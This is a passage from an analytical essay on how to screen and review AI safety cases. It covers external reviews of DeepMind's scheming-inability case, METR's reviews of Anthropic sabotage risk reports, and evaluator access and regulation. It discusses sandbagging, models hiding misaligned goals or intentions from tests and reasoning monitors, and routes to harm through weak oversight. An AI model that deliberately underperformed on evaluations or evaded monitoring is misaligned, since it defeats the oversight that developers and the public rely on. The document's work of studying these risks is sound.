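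These results would mean little if Astra had only learned to recognise the attackers that OpenAI used in training. OpenAI addresses this possibility by using attackers that it had kept out of training for half of the fixed prompts and all of the conversational attacks. It calls the improvement "promising evidence" that Astra's robustness extends to new attacks, "since these attackers were held out and quite different" from those in training. The warrant is that a model that resists unfamiliar attackers will probably resist others. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), outside reviewers ask developers to explain this kind of inference from a test to the situation that matters.

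The conclusion is more than a bare assertion and would pass the structural test, but the reasoning is thin at an important point. The inference depends on how far the new attackers differed from the old ones, and in the jailbreak section OpenAI describes them only as "quite different". A full explanation would include how they differed and what result would have counted against the conclusion.

A substantive reviewer would also question the comparison with Sol. OpenAI acknowledges that the attackers had designed the fixed prompts to break earlier models, so it expected those models to do badly. Astra's advantage over Sol on these prompts may therefore partly reflect how they were chosen. The conversational test is better evidence because the attackers could adapt to whichever model they faced. Even then, being more robust than Sol does not make Astra safe enough to release, and OpenAI notes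 that these tests cover only one layer of its protections.

OpenAI has also published a criterion for its conclusion, in the form of a definition of Critical cyber capability. A model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. This criterion describes an ability and not a test score, so OpenAI still needs a warrant to connect test scores to that ability.

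In August 2026 OpenAI concluded from test results and expert assessments that it could not "rule out" this level of capability. That conclusion required less evidence than ruling the capability out would have, and OpenAI risked only being too cautious if it was wrong.

Anthropic often argues by comparison in its recent system cards. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says that the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had judged to pose very low alignment risk, and that Opus 5 shows no new worrying alignment properties. This is a better argument than the one about Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, because Anthropic had judged Fable 5 to be low-risk but Opus 4 to be possibly dangerous. The unstated assumption is that a model is safe if it is no more capable and no worse behaved than a safe one.

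A comparison like this is only as reliable as the earlier assessment, which a screener may have to trace through several documents. The card for Claude Opus 4.8 refers readers to two earlier reports for Anthropic's view of alignment risk, in a passage that the blogger thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.8*. American nuclear companies can also rely on earlier work when they use an approved method, but the regulator has examined that work, whereas Anthropic is relying on its own judgement.

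Outsiders can dispute such reasoning once it is published. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi rejects an inference from experiments that the model had failed. He argues that a smart user would have noticed the problem and tried to fix it. This objection concerns the quality of Anthropic's reasoning, so it belongs in a substantive review.

### Hazardous and commercially sensitive details

Developers can reply that they leave out details for good reasons, and Reed and colleagues suggest several possible ones. An example question might reveal something dangerous, or end up in later models' training data and spoil the test. A full account of elicitation might help attackers or competitors.

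They answer that a developer can publish one example question with the sensitive parts removed and ask an independent body to vouch for its elicitation, as STREAM already suggests for hazardous details. When scoring the reports, they were willing to give credit for details withheld this way.

Secrecy is a better excuse for leaving out data and methods than for leaving out the warrant, the reason the evidence supports the conclusion. OpenAI could have explained, without publishing any test questions, why o3's expert-level scores did not mean that it could help novices. There may be exceptions, because explaining exactly which skill an attacker lacks could tell the attacker what to learn. In those cases, an independent body could vouch for the explanation as well as for the data and methods.

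Differences in what developers publish also weaken the excuse that these details are too sensitive to release. OpenAI and Anthropic published human scores on the virology test, and Google DeepMind published confidence intervals.

A developer may have a good reason for not naming the results that would change its mind. It may be weighing many kinds of evidence together, and a fixed threshold could misrepresent that judgement. Reed and colleagues accept this, and propose that developers publish in advance an indicative, revisable list of results that would suggest a much higher risk. Stein-Perlman thinks that explaining how a company interprets its results "should be easy", whereas better elicitation would take more resources.

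## What outside reviewers found in published safety cases

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each published explicit arguments that particular models are safe in one respect, which most evaluation reports don't include. Outside reviewers have examined these arguments at length and described both their review methods and their findings. Their accounts help show which faults a screener could catch in a real AI safety case.

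### DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro

In May 2025 DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals the developer did not intend. DeepMind claimed that Gemini 2.5 Pro, when used inside the company, "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned".

DeepMind argued that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances that it can use. It then argued, based on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities. The argument depends on whether a model needs both abilities to cause severe harm and whether the tests measure them.

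Six reviewers led by Stephen Barrett published their assessment in April 2026 as *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, and together they spent roughly four person-months. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified its main claim before they began and could comment on a draft near the end.

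The reviewers first studied Assurance 2.0, the strict method of writing safety arguments described earlier. Each then read the case alone and wrote down doubts. Together they checked its scope, notation and logic, modelled the system, and worked out ways it could cause severe harm. Some of them weighed the evidence while others looked for counter-examples. Finally they wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments that DeepMind had not justified its conclusion.

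The reviewers were likely to find many faults because they set out to show that the system was unsafe to deploy, a deliberate technique for countering the authors' confirmation bias. They also judged what may have been a research paper by the standard for a deployment decision, and one of them, Robin Bloomfield, had helped devise Assurance 2.0. The kinds of fault they found are therefore more informative than the number.

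### Defects visible on a first reading

When the reviewers first read the case, they could already tell that it was incomplete, and many of the problems they later wrote up were "immediately evident" as doubts. This was true of the team's combined notes. Reviewers with more experience of AI and safety assurance noticed more, so a single inexperienced screener would have noticed less.

The reviewers do not list all their early doubts, but a careful reader could find the following gaps without further investigation:

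| Gap in DeepMind's case | Question a screener could have sent |
|---|---|
| No definition of "severe harm" | How many deaths, or how large a loss, would count? |
| Unclear purpose | Did DeepMind use this case to decide whether to deploy the model, or is it research? |
| No model of the system | Does the claim cover the language model alone, or also its tools, memory and monitoring software? |
| No model of its environment | Does "internal deployment" mean Google DeepMind or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees? |
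| A main claim broader than the argument | Does the claim cover all severe harm, or only harm through scheming? |
| Missing warrants | Why do these test tasks show the kind of stealth that real scheming would need? |
| Unresolved defeaters | Why does DeepMind accept the risks that it lists itself? |

Because of these gaps, the reviewers had to define severe harm themselves, as an incident that causes losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. They also had to draw up an 11-part model of the system, including the people who supervise it. They read two other DeepMind documents to find out what the case was for, and were still unsure.

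The missing warrants are less clear-cut than the other gaps. DeepMind stated that its tasks reflect the stealth needed for real scheming, which is the warrant linking the test results to the conclusion. But it supported this statement only by pointing to the tasks, without explaining why they are representative. The warrant might pass the structural test proposed earlier, but it would not satisfy Assurance 2.0.

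*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, by three researchers at York, identifies a clearer example in a published template for AI safety cases. The template attaches evidence to the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack", with no argument connecting the two. A developer who filled in that template would produce something like Version B, the bare score for Model M.

A screener should ignore some of the reviewers' complaints about form. For example, they objected to DeepMind's argument that the model lacked one ability or the other, because guidance on the notation discourages either/or arguments. Readers can easily follow such an argument, so a screener shouldn't send a safety case back for using one.

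The early notes also contained a few significant doubts that the reviewers never developed. One was that DeepMind called its argument an inability argument but relied on human oversight, which suggests a control argument. Another was that a model needs no stealth if nobody is monitoring it effectively. Both concern the central logic of the case, but the reviewers ran out of time to pursue them, even in a three-month project.

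### Defects that needed a full review

There was less evidence than the number of tests suggested. In nine of the eleven awareness tests, the model had to realise that it could not finish a task without changing a configuration file. The reviewers counted about three distinct tests among the eleven, and noted that a model might fail them because it gave up easily or used its tools badly. They thought two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim and two were weak evidence against it. In one of the latter, models had swayed people's decisions without detection between 35% and 56% of the time.

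Overall, the reviewers found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does poorly on tasks like these, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks the abilities that would matter in real use. To reach this judgement, they had to study what each task required and consider other reasons for failure. A screener could not have reached it from the document's structure.

The reviewers also found routes to severe harm that might not require the model to evade its overseers or work out its situation. In one scenario, a researcher tests the model in an enclosed environment but mistakenly gives it powerful credentials and open internet access. The model would need neither ability, because the mistake would already have given it the access it needed.

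The possibility that the model held back during the tests, known as sandbagging, is relevant to both screening and substantive review. A screener could notice that DeepMind acknowledged it as a limitation but did nothing to rule it out. The reviewers went further and argued that a model with even modest strategic awareness could fail the tests on purpose, so DeepMind was assuming the inability it wanted to demonstrate. This resembles the circular argument in the Model M example, except that DeepMind left the circularity implicit.

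### The premise about human oversight

One box in DeepMind's diagram contains the claim that humans under default oversight, meaning a company's ordinary supervision, "cannot cause severe harm". DeepMind used it to decide how much stealth a dangerous model would need. If ordinary employees cannot cause severe harm under normal supervision, a model under similar supervision would need the stealth of an exceptional human to do so.

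DeepMind labelled the evidence for this claim "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found neither. Instead they found a short paragraph in which DeepMind asserted that oversight had historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company. From this DeepMind inferred that an AI under comparable oversight would need similar skill. The reviewers called this "an intuitive analogy".

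The analogy assumes that ordinary oversight has prevented severe harm in the past, that companies will supervise AI at least as closely as they supervise people, and that AI resembles people in the ways that matter for oversight. DeepMind itself listed reasons to doubt the last two assumptions but did not answer them. For instance, AI systems can act faster than people, and companies may have economic reasons to supervise them less.

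The inference from people to AI is weak, but it is more than a bare assertion because DeepMind gave a reason that the reviewers could challenge. Lord Hodge similarly distinguished inadequate reasoning from no reasoning in *Griffiths v TUI*. The statement about history is a bare assertion because DeepMind named no companies, incidents or records to support it. The label obscures this by suggesting that evidence exists.

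A screener with no knowledge of AI could have exposed the problem by asking to see the threat modelling. DeepMind could then have supplied it, if it existed, or relabelled the premise as an assumption. The relabelled premise would have passed the screen, and the reviewers would have known from the start that the stealth threshold rested on an unsupported assumption.

The reviewers needed outside knowledge to show that the premise was doubtful. They point to two incidents that caused large losses without exceptional stealth. Their main counter-example is the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a faulty software update from a security company crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and, by one estimate, cost the UK alone at least $2 billion. They also cite Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost more than $460 million in 2012 after a faulty software release sent over four million orders to the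 market in 45 minutes.

DeepMind could point out that Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' own threshold of $1 billion, and that both incidents were accidents, whereas DeepMind was mainly concerned with sabotage. It could narrow its premise to deliberate harm. But CrowdStrike would still be a problem for the narrower premise, because if an honest mistake can pass a company's checks and do that much damage, a saboteur might succeed by writing something that looks like an honest mistake.

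### Whether the reviewers should have stopped early

The reviewers write that if they had been in close contact with DeepMind, they could have quickly rejected the case for problems they found very early. They would have asked for the missing material, such as a model of the system and a full analysis of the routes to harm, before spending more time on the case. Without that contact, they filled the gaps themselves.

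The reviewers did not know who would use DeepMind's model, so they considered what might happen if it had access to Android, Search and Google's other worldwide services. They could have skipped much of this if DeepMind had told them early on that only a few of its own researchers would use the model, under stated restrictions.

However, asking for the missing material would not have revealed the CrowdStrike counter-example or the overlap between the tests. DeepMind could have supplied a precise definition of severe harm and a clear diagram of the system, and its evidence would have been just as weak. The reviewers also found that analysing the risks themselves deepened their understanding and kept them from adopting DeepMind's view of the problem. An early rejection should therefore only postpone the full review.

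The reviewers also praise the case as "unusually explicit" about its structure and its dependence on test results, compared with most public justifications for deploying advanced models. Many of its gaps were easy to see because DeepMind had drawn a diagram of its argument. A screener who refused this case but accepted vaguer system cards would punish the developer that had explained itself best. The reviewers also worry that published criticism could discourage developers from sharing safety cases. Returning this case with the questions in the table would have been better than refusing it.

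### Reviewing with the developer's help

The reviewers of Anthropic's reports had much closer contact with the developer. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examines Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 pose very little sabotage risk, which Anthropic defines as the risk that misaligned actions a model takes on its own initiative contribute to a later catastrophe. METR read the unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and sample data from its tests, and agreed that the risk was low.

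METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that its assessment would depend on. One was that training had not directly rewarded or punished the model for what it wrote in its reasoning, since this could teach a model to leave out bad intentions. Anthropic first replied that the amount of such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that it might not have been, and revised parts of its report. A screen would have missed this problem because Anthropic's first answer was clear and specific.

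METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. In both reviews, METR rated each major claim separately for the information behind it and the rigour of the reasoning, then stated whether it agreed. A count of its ratings gives:

| | Opus 4 and 4.1 (October 2025) | Opus 4.6 (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Claims rated | 16 | 15 |
| Claims with significant problems of information | 3 | 0 |
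| Claims with significant problems of reasoning | 3 | 8 |
| Claims with which METR fully agreed | 14 | 9 |

These numbers make any decline in Anthropic's reasoning look larger than it was. The October ratings apply to a report that Anthropic had already revised in response to criticism, while the March ratings apply to a report as Anthropic first submitted it. An earlier draft of the October review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, compared with 3 and 9 in the published review. METR also reviewed a revised version of the March report but recommends that readers use its review of the original (METR, 2026).

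The ratings for Opus 4.6 show that a report can contain enough information but a weak argument. METR objected mainly that Anthropic had relied on tests of the model's behaviour without examining in depth whether the model recognised them as tests, and that it had given little evidence of the upper limit of the model's abilities. METR was "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from these tests.

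Two of METR's smaller complaints concerned bare assertions in an Anthropic report that otherwise gives reasons. Anthropic wrote that poisoned training data "would struggle to compete" with ordinary training on any significant quantity of clean data, and that certain kinds of self-spreading misalignment seemed unlikely and ineffective. In both cases, METR noted that the reasoning "is not spelled out" and that the statement was not obviously true. METR sent Anthropic its draft review on 25 February. Anthropic returned a revised report six days later, and METR dropped both complaints. A screener could also have found these sentences, but should have returned the report with a note rather than refusing it, because neither sentence was important enough to justify refusal.

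### A survey used as evidence

Anthropic's main evidence about the limits of Opus 4.6 was a survey of its own staff. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 participants believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better supporting software. METR pointed out that three of them had first answered "likely" and two "already possible". Anthropic had followed up with these five and reported that they had changed their minds.

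METR returned to the survey in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which it sent to Anthropic in late April. This later review covers a different argument, that Opus 4.6 and weaker models are very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. According to the review, one of the five never directly answered the question again, and the lowest answer on offer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, Anthropic would have reported the same result.

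A screener who asked for the survey questions could have spotted the problem with the answers. Judging how far to trust employees' predictions about AI would have taken more expertise. METR doubted those predictions partly because its own experiments had shown that developers misjudge AI's effect on their work.

Anthropic's argument about research also didn't justify the link between its evidence and its conclusion. Anthropic examined only whether the model could automate AI research, which it called an "early proxy" for dangerous research in other fields. METR thought the proxy was probably right but wanted an explicit argument that AI research would be automated first. It also objected that a model could greatly speed up AI research without automating all of it.

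METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any dangerous field of science. METR said it would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in Anthropic's original report. It judged the conclusion separately from the argument, and so avoided crediting Anthropic with reasons that Anthropic had not given.

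METR's close contact with Anthropic came with limits on what it could publish. In the 2026 reviews, Anthropic could veto publication entirely, although METR wants to limit this power to the removal of sensitive information. In March, METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. METR also could not publish Anthropic's answers to the 2025 checklist, and it had interviewed only one employee to check them before publication. Readers have to trust METR on these points, but they can check the review of DeepMind's case against the public document.

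METR has since proposed that developers work with it to produce evidence on set questions about their internal use of AI, including whether their systems could get away with causing serious harm. Because the outside assessor chooses the questions, a developer would find it harder to leave out an awkward subject.

### Safety cases that rely on tests

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* makes a more basic criticism of AI safety cases. AI researchers justify them by their record in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, but the paper argues that this record is no reason to trust the AI version if researchers leave out those industries' methods. Engineers in those industries identify hazards from the start of a project, reduce the risk from each, and keep the safety case up to date until the system goes out of service. Research on AI safety cases has mostly dealt with the decision to deploy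 a finished model.

They compare this with aircraft, which are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". A developer who skips this work risks producing what they call "paper safety", a document that only confirms what the developer already believed.

The outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case similarly concluded in one of their counter-cases that DeepMind relied almost entirely on test results and offered little assurance about how it controls changes to the model, protects its testing software or resists commercial pressure to weaken oversight. The reviewers recommend that developers supply a log of hazards, numerical targets for reducing risk and an assessment of the remaining risk.

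A screener should not require all of this before admitting an argument to review. DeepMind could have explained its reasoning clearly without a hazard log, and few developers could produce the full set of documents today. Missing documents should count against the conclusion in the full review. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* also warns against turning safety arguments into fixed standards, because a safety case has to change with the system. This is a strong objection to a screen that prescribes particular tests or documents, but a much weaker objection to one that requires only reasons.

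Nor would a hazard log prevent paper safety by itself, since the Nimrod's safety case also had a list of hazards.

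## Arguments written by the developer of the system

Developers normally write the safety cases for their own AI systems, so most authors stand to gain from the conclusions. Google DeepMind and Anthropic both did when they published their safety arguments. One proposal is to screen every author's case the same way and allow for self-interest later, when weighing the argument. The other is to require more from developers before a full review begins.

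### Two rules for self-interested authors

The argument for treating all authors alike runs as follows:

1. A screen checks whether a reader can assess a document.
2. The answer depends on the claims, evidence, assumptions and warrants in the document, whoever wrote them.
3. Self-interest makes it more likely that some of these are false or one-sided.
4. The substantive reviewer decides whether they are false or one-sided, so the screener should ignore who wrote them.

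The argument for a higher bar starts from the developer's situation:

1. The developer chooses the tests, holds the data and gains from release.
2. It can therefore leave out unfavourable results, and nobody can see the omission by reading the document.
3. A substantive reviewer who relies on the developer for data may miss the omission too.
4. The screener should therefore demand something extra from developers, such as an outsider's confirmation of the results.

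The neutral argument wrongly assumes that the document contains everything a reader needs. Suppose the developer of Model M had run ten different sets of 40 tasks and reported only the lowest score. A model just capable of reaching the threshold would score 3 or lower on a single set about 3% of the time, but the lowest of its ten scores would be that low about 25% of the time. Version C, the developer's fullest account, would read the same whether the developer had run one set or ten. A suspicious reviewer could trust it less, but would need to know how many sets the developer ran to judge how much less.

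The argument for holding developers to a higher bar is right about omissions, but omissions are hard to detect because one party controls the tests and the data, and that party need not be the developer. A university laboratory that ran ten sets of tasks and published only the most striking result would mislead readers just as badly. A higher bar only for developers therefore does not fit the problem. An outsider's confirmation is also worth less if the outsider needs the developer's permission to do the work.

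A screener can instead ask every author the same extra questions, such as who chose the tests, what other tests of the same ability anyone ran, who holds the records, and who gains if readers accept the conclusion. The author should also state that the document includes every relevant result. Anyone who knowingly left out a result would then have made a false statement, which is easier to punish than silence. Developers will usually have more to disclose than outsiders, so a neutral rule can still require more of them.

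A developer's safety case is closer to an argument that a party makes on its own behalf than to expert evidence, which is supposed to give the court independent help. *Kennedy v Cordia* lists the witness's impartiality among the considerations for admitting expert evidence, but that is a weak reason for holding a developer's safety case to a higher bar. Judges hear barristers whose clients want to win, and they can rely on the other side to respond. A safety review may have no other side, so the substantive reviewer has to look for the objections that an opponent would have raised.

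### Three documents about Model M

Version C is a developer's well-reasoned argument. A neutral screener would admit it once the developer had answered the extra questions. A screener applying the higher bar would hold it until an outsider had confirmed the results. That delay would keep the argument from the substantive reviewer, who may be the outsider best placed to check it.

An independent evaluator with nothing to gain might write, "After two weeks of testing, we conclude that Model M cannot carry out a network intrusion without human help." Both rules should reject this, because a higher bar for developers does not lower the bar for anyone else. It would pass only under a rule that let disinterested authors give fewer reasons. Such a rule would be a mistake, because an honest tester can choose tasks that are too easy or run out of time, and a reader could not tell from this sentence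 whether that had happened. The screener should send it back with the same questions as Version B, about the tasks, the threshold and the effort to draw out the model's ability.

If the developer paid for or edited an evaluator's report, anyone applying the higher bar would first have to decide whether the report counts as the developer's own document. A neutral screener can skip that question and look at payment and editing separately.

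Payment may bias an evaluator's judgement, but readers can still examine the evaluator's reasons unless someone edits them out. Suppose the evaluator wrote that Model M had refused 20 of the 37 tasks it failed, so the score was weak evidence of what it could do. If the developer deleted that sentence as confidential, the rest of the report might pass the screen and mislead its readers. A paid evaluator's report may therefore be easier to screen than an unpaid evaluator's if only the paid evaluator controlled the final text. The screener should ask who could change the text, what they changed, and whether the evaluator was free to tell readers about the changes.

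### Reasons that the public cannot see

A published report may lack a step in its reasoning because the developer redacted it. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, carried out a pilot review of OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions. If a step is missing from the summary, the public cannot tell whether OpenAI removed it or the evaluators never had it, but a reviewer with the full report could.

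thezvi quotes the better terms that Apollo Research negotiated for its later work at OpenAI. Under them, OpenAI cannot ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report this and explain how it limits the conclusions, so readers would at least know where the gap is.

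A screener could require an entry like this one, for an invented item, wherever an author withholds something that the argument depends on:

> The two specialists' records of past intrusions (March 2026) are withheld because they identify the victims. The specialists hold the records, which support the claim that an attacker needs all four steps. Without the records, the conclusion fails. A reviewer at a government AI institute read every record and agrees that each intrusion involved all four steps.

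This entry lets a reader follow the argument and see exactly what they must take on trust. The description of the item's role matters most, because withholding one document can do more harm than withholding ten minor ones if the whole conclusion depends on it. The entry should also describe what the checker did. A statement such as "Independent experts have reviewed the confidential evidence and are satisfied" only adds a second unsupported claim to the author's own.

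The screener should ask for the fullest version available and record which version passed. A public version that marks what was removed can pass on its own. If the developer has removed the reasoning without saying so, the full version may pass while the public version fails, and the developer should not cite the pass as if it covered both.

### What current rules ask developers to write

Some rules already require reasons, while others require only a summary:

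| Rule | Document | What it must contain | Who sees the full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Model Report | Reasons | The EU's AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | Transparency report | Summaries | The developer, which must keep it |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3 | Risk Report | Reasons | Anthropic, and outside reviewers in some circumstances |
| OpenAI's September 2026 proposal | Safety case for a training run | Reasons | Senior managers |

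The European Union's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) makes the most explicit demand. Under "Reasons for proceeding", developers who sign it must give "a detailed justification" for why the gravest risks from a model are acceptable, describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and explain how they decided to go ahead. If one of those conditions occurs, they must update the report. Version B would not meet this standard, but Version C might, since it lists assumptions that could fail and a result that would have changed the conclusion.

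The Code also addresses some omissions that a self-interested developer might make. Developers must report all results relevant to understanding the risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, because random samples are harder to slant than chosen examples. The AI Office receives the report without redactions, unless national security law requires them. The developer publishes a summary if it considers one necessary, and can remove sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken its safeguards.

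A developer acting in good faith may send the full report up to 15 business days late, but only if it sends an interim version without delay. The justification is one of the few parts that the interim version must include, and most of the test results can follow later.

However, this is not a screen, because the Code lets developers release a model before the AI Office has read the report. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to act after release by requesting information, demanding access to a model or having it recalled, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

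The structural test would also expose a gap in the Code. A developer can do less work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an older reference model, provided that it justifies the comparison. But the reference model may have been on the market before the Code appeared, as long as the developer knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. A chain of comparisons could therefore end in a model for which nobody has written a safety argument. The screener should ask the developer either to supply that argument or to declare the older model's safety as an assumption.

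California takes a different approach in SB 53, its 2025 law on the most capable AI models. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the state trusts developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies verify the developers' claims. Large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer could comply by reporting its tests and results without explaining why they show that the model is safe enough.

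SB 53 has stronger rules about honesty and redaction. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which would give some force to a signed statement that nothing relevant is missing. A developer that redacts a published document must keep the full text for five years. It must also describe what kind of material it removed and justify the removal, as far as it can without revealing that material. A screener could also ask what part the missing passage plays in the argument.

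Singer and colleagues note that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York (the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027) and Illinois (SB 315). The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed in 2025 would also have required developers to keep enough detail about their tests for outsiders to repeat them. That requirement covered methods, so a developer could have met it without giving any reasons. The original version of SB 813, another California bill, would have let private bodies designated by the state's attorney general certify AI systems. Those bodies would have decided much of what developers had to show them, including whether developers had to give reasons.

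Developers subject to several of these rules can address them in one document. In May 2026, OpenAI published a single governance framework to explain how its practices meet both SB 53 and the EU Code (OpenAI, 2026). If developers also write one report for both, the reasons the Code requires could improve what Californians read, but only if developers keep those reasons in the public version.

The company policies require more reasoning than SB 53 does, but the companies wrote them and can change them. Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since February 2026, commits the company to publishing regular Risk Reports that explain how a model's abilities, the ways it could cause harm and the company's safeguards combine into an overall level of risk. METR has reviewed two such arguments in detail.

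OpenAI's September proposal covers the training of its models. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", so its current documents may not be full safety cases. IT之家 reports that the managers in charge of a training run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. This would give them a reason to argue carefully, but they are also likely to want the run to continue. The managers with a veto, who include the head of safety and the chief scientist, all work for OpenAI.

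One part of the proposal could offset this. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi's summary of the guidelines includes "dissents (pre-mortems)", in which people imagine that a project has failed and explain why. If OpenAI attached these to the safety case, a reviewer would receive specific doubts from people who know the system well. thezvi thinks following all the guidelines would be a great improvement but still not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

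### Outside evaluators in late 2026

A developer can also ask outsiders to examine its work, and the largest companies promised more outside review in September 2026. Anthropic pledged to bring in independent evaluators with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge. On 29 September, executives from six companies signed a White House accord that includes a promise to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord is voluntary, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

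Anthropic's first embedded partner was Accenture, a consulting firm that also promotes Anthropic's tools to businesses. NPR found that the two companies' press releases did not address the possible conflict of interest.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce, a research nonprofit, has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, and will see safety case documents. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will analyse training runs. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish findings.

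Critics replied that this was much less than Altman had promised. The assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that interviews matter because employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. CNA reports that developers also worry about evaluators taking secrets to rivals.

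An evaluator with limited access can still give good reasons, but they support narrower claims. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assessment covers less than METR had proposed. A careful report on one training run could pass any screen, and OpenAI could then cite it for a broader claim about how it trains all its models. The screener should compare the question the evaluator answered with the claim the developer uses the report to support. According to thezvi, none of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, so their reports could not support a claim that it does.

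The second stage of Transluce's work, planned for early 2027, may be more useful for judging OpenAI's reasoning. OpenAI intends to show Transluce how test results inform its decisions to release models, a step that many public evaluation reports leave out. Transluce will not be able to share results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

Time is another limit. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate GPT-6 Astra before its release but received four. It had already reduced the scope of its work. SecureBio disclosed this under AEF-1, a voluntary standard with questions about evaluators' working conditions and conflicts of interest. AEF-1 notes that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days, and the EU Code gives the same figure as appropriate for most evaluations. The disclosure lets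 readers see that a low score from SecureBio would be weaker evidence than the same score after a month of testing. AEF-1's questions would suit a neutral screen well if developers also had to answer them about their own tests.

An evaluator that refuses payment from a developer can still have reasons to please it. METR takes no payment from AI companies for its work, but it has disclosed that access to unreleased models and free use of the companies' products give it an incentive to stay on good terms with them. An evaluator may also stand to gain financially from the developer in the future. thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Authors should disclose such ties because they affect how much weight a report deserves, but the ties do not make the report's reasoning harder to follow.

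Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that companies can "almost dictate terms" to evaluators, and that only legal mandates for outside evaluation would change this. NPR found no law that requires it. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute offers to help develop best practice but does not seek to mandate requirements. The EU Code asks signatories to use qualified outside evaluators for most new models and to give the AI Office any available reports from them, while the evaluators keep control over publication. A developer that searches early and finds no suitable evaluator may go ahead without one, but must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable.

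## Conclusions and arguments generated by machines

Software can now generate most of what a safety reviewer reads, including test scores, risk ratings and whole arguments with evidence and warrants. A developer who submits this material still stands to gain from the conclusion, but the material may have no author who can explain it.

### Ratings, arguments and signed drafts

Suppose the developer of Model M runs a program over the records of its 40 test tasks, and the program prints "Intrusion risk: low (0.07)". This is a bare machine output, a score or rating with no reasoning attached. If the developer gives the same records to a language model, which writes five pages arguing that Model M cannot carry out an intrusion, those pages are a machine-written argument. If the head of security testing then checks, corrects and signs them, they become a machine-drafted argument that a named person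 has adopted.

| | Does a reasons test apply? | Who answers for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Bare output | Yes, if the developer uses it as a conclusion. The reasons have to come from outside the program. | The developer, which chose the program |
| Machine-written argument | Yes, as for a human author | The developer as an organisation, but no individual has vouched for the reasoning |
| Machine-drafted argument that someone adopts | Yes | The person who signed it |

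Some machine outputs don't need reasons of their own. Software may also have counted the 3 of 40 tasks that Model M solved, but that count is evidence, so a reader only needs to know how the testers obtained it. "Low" is a conclusion about what the evidence means. It rests on the authority of the program, just as Version A rests on the authority of the head of security testing, and the two decimal places give it no further support. Unlike the program, the head of security testing could at least explain the opinion later.

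The developer can fix this by giving reasons to trust the program, such as how often its ratings of earlier models turned out to be right and why Model M is similar enough for that record to apply. A track record can support an expert's unexplained judgement in the same way, and in both cases it is weaker evidence about rare or new dangers.

### Proposed Rule 707

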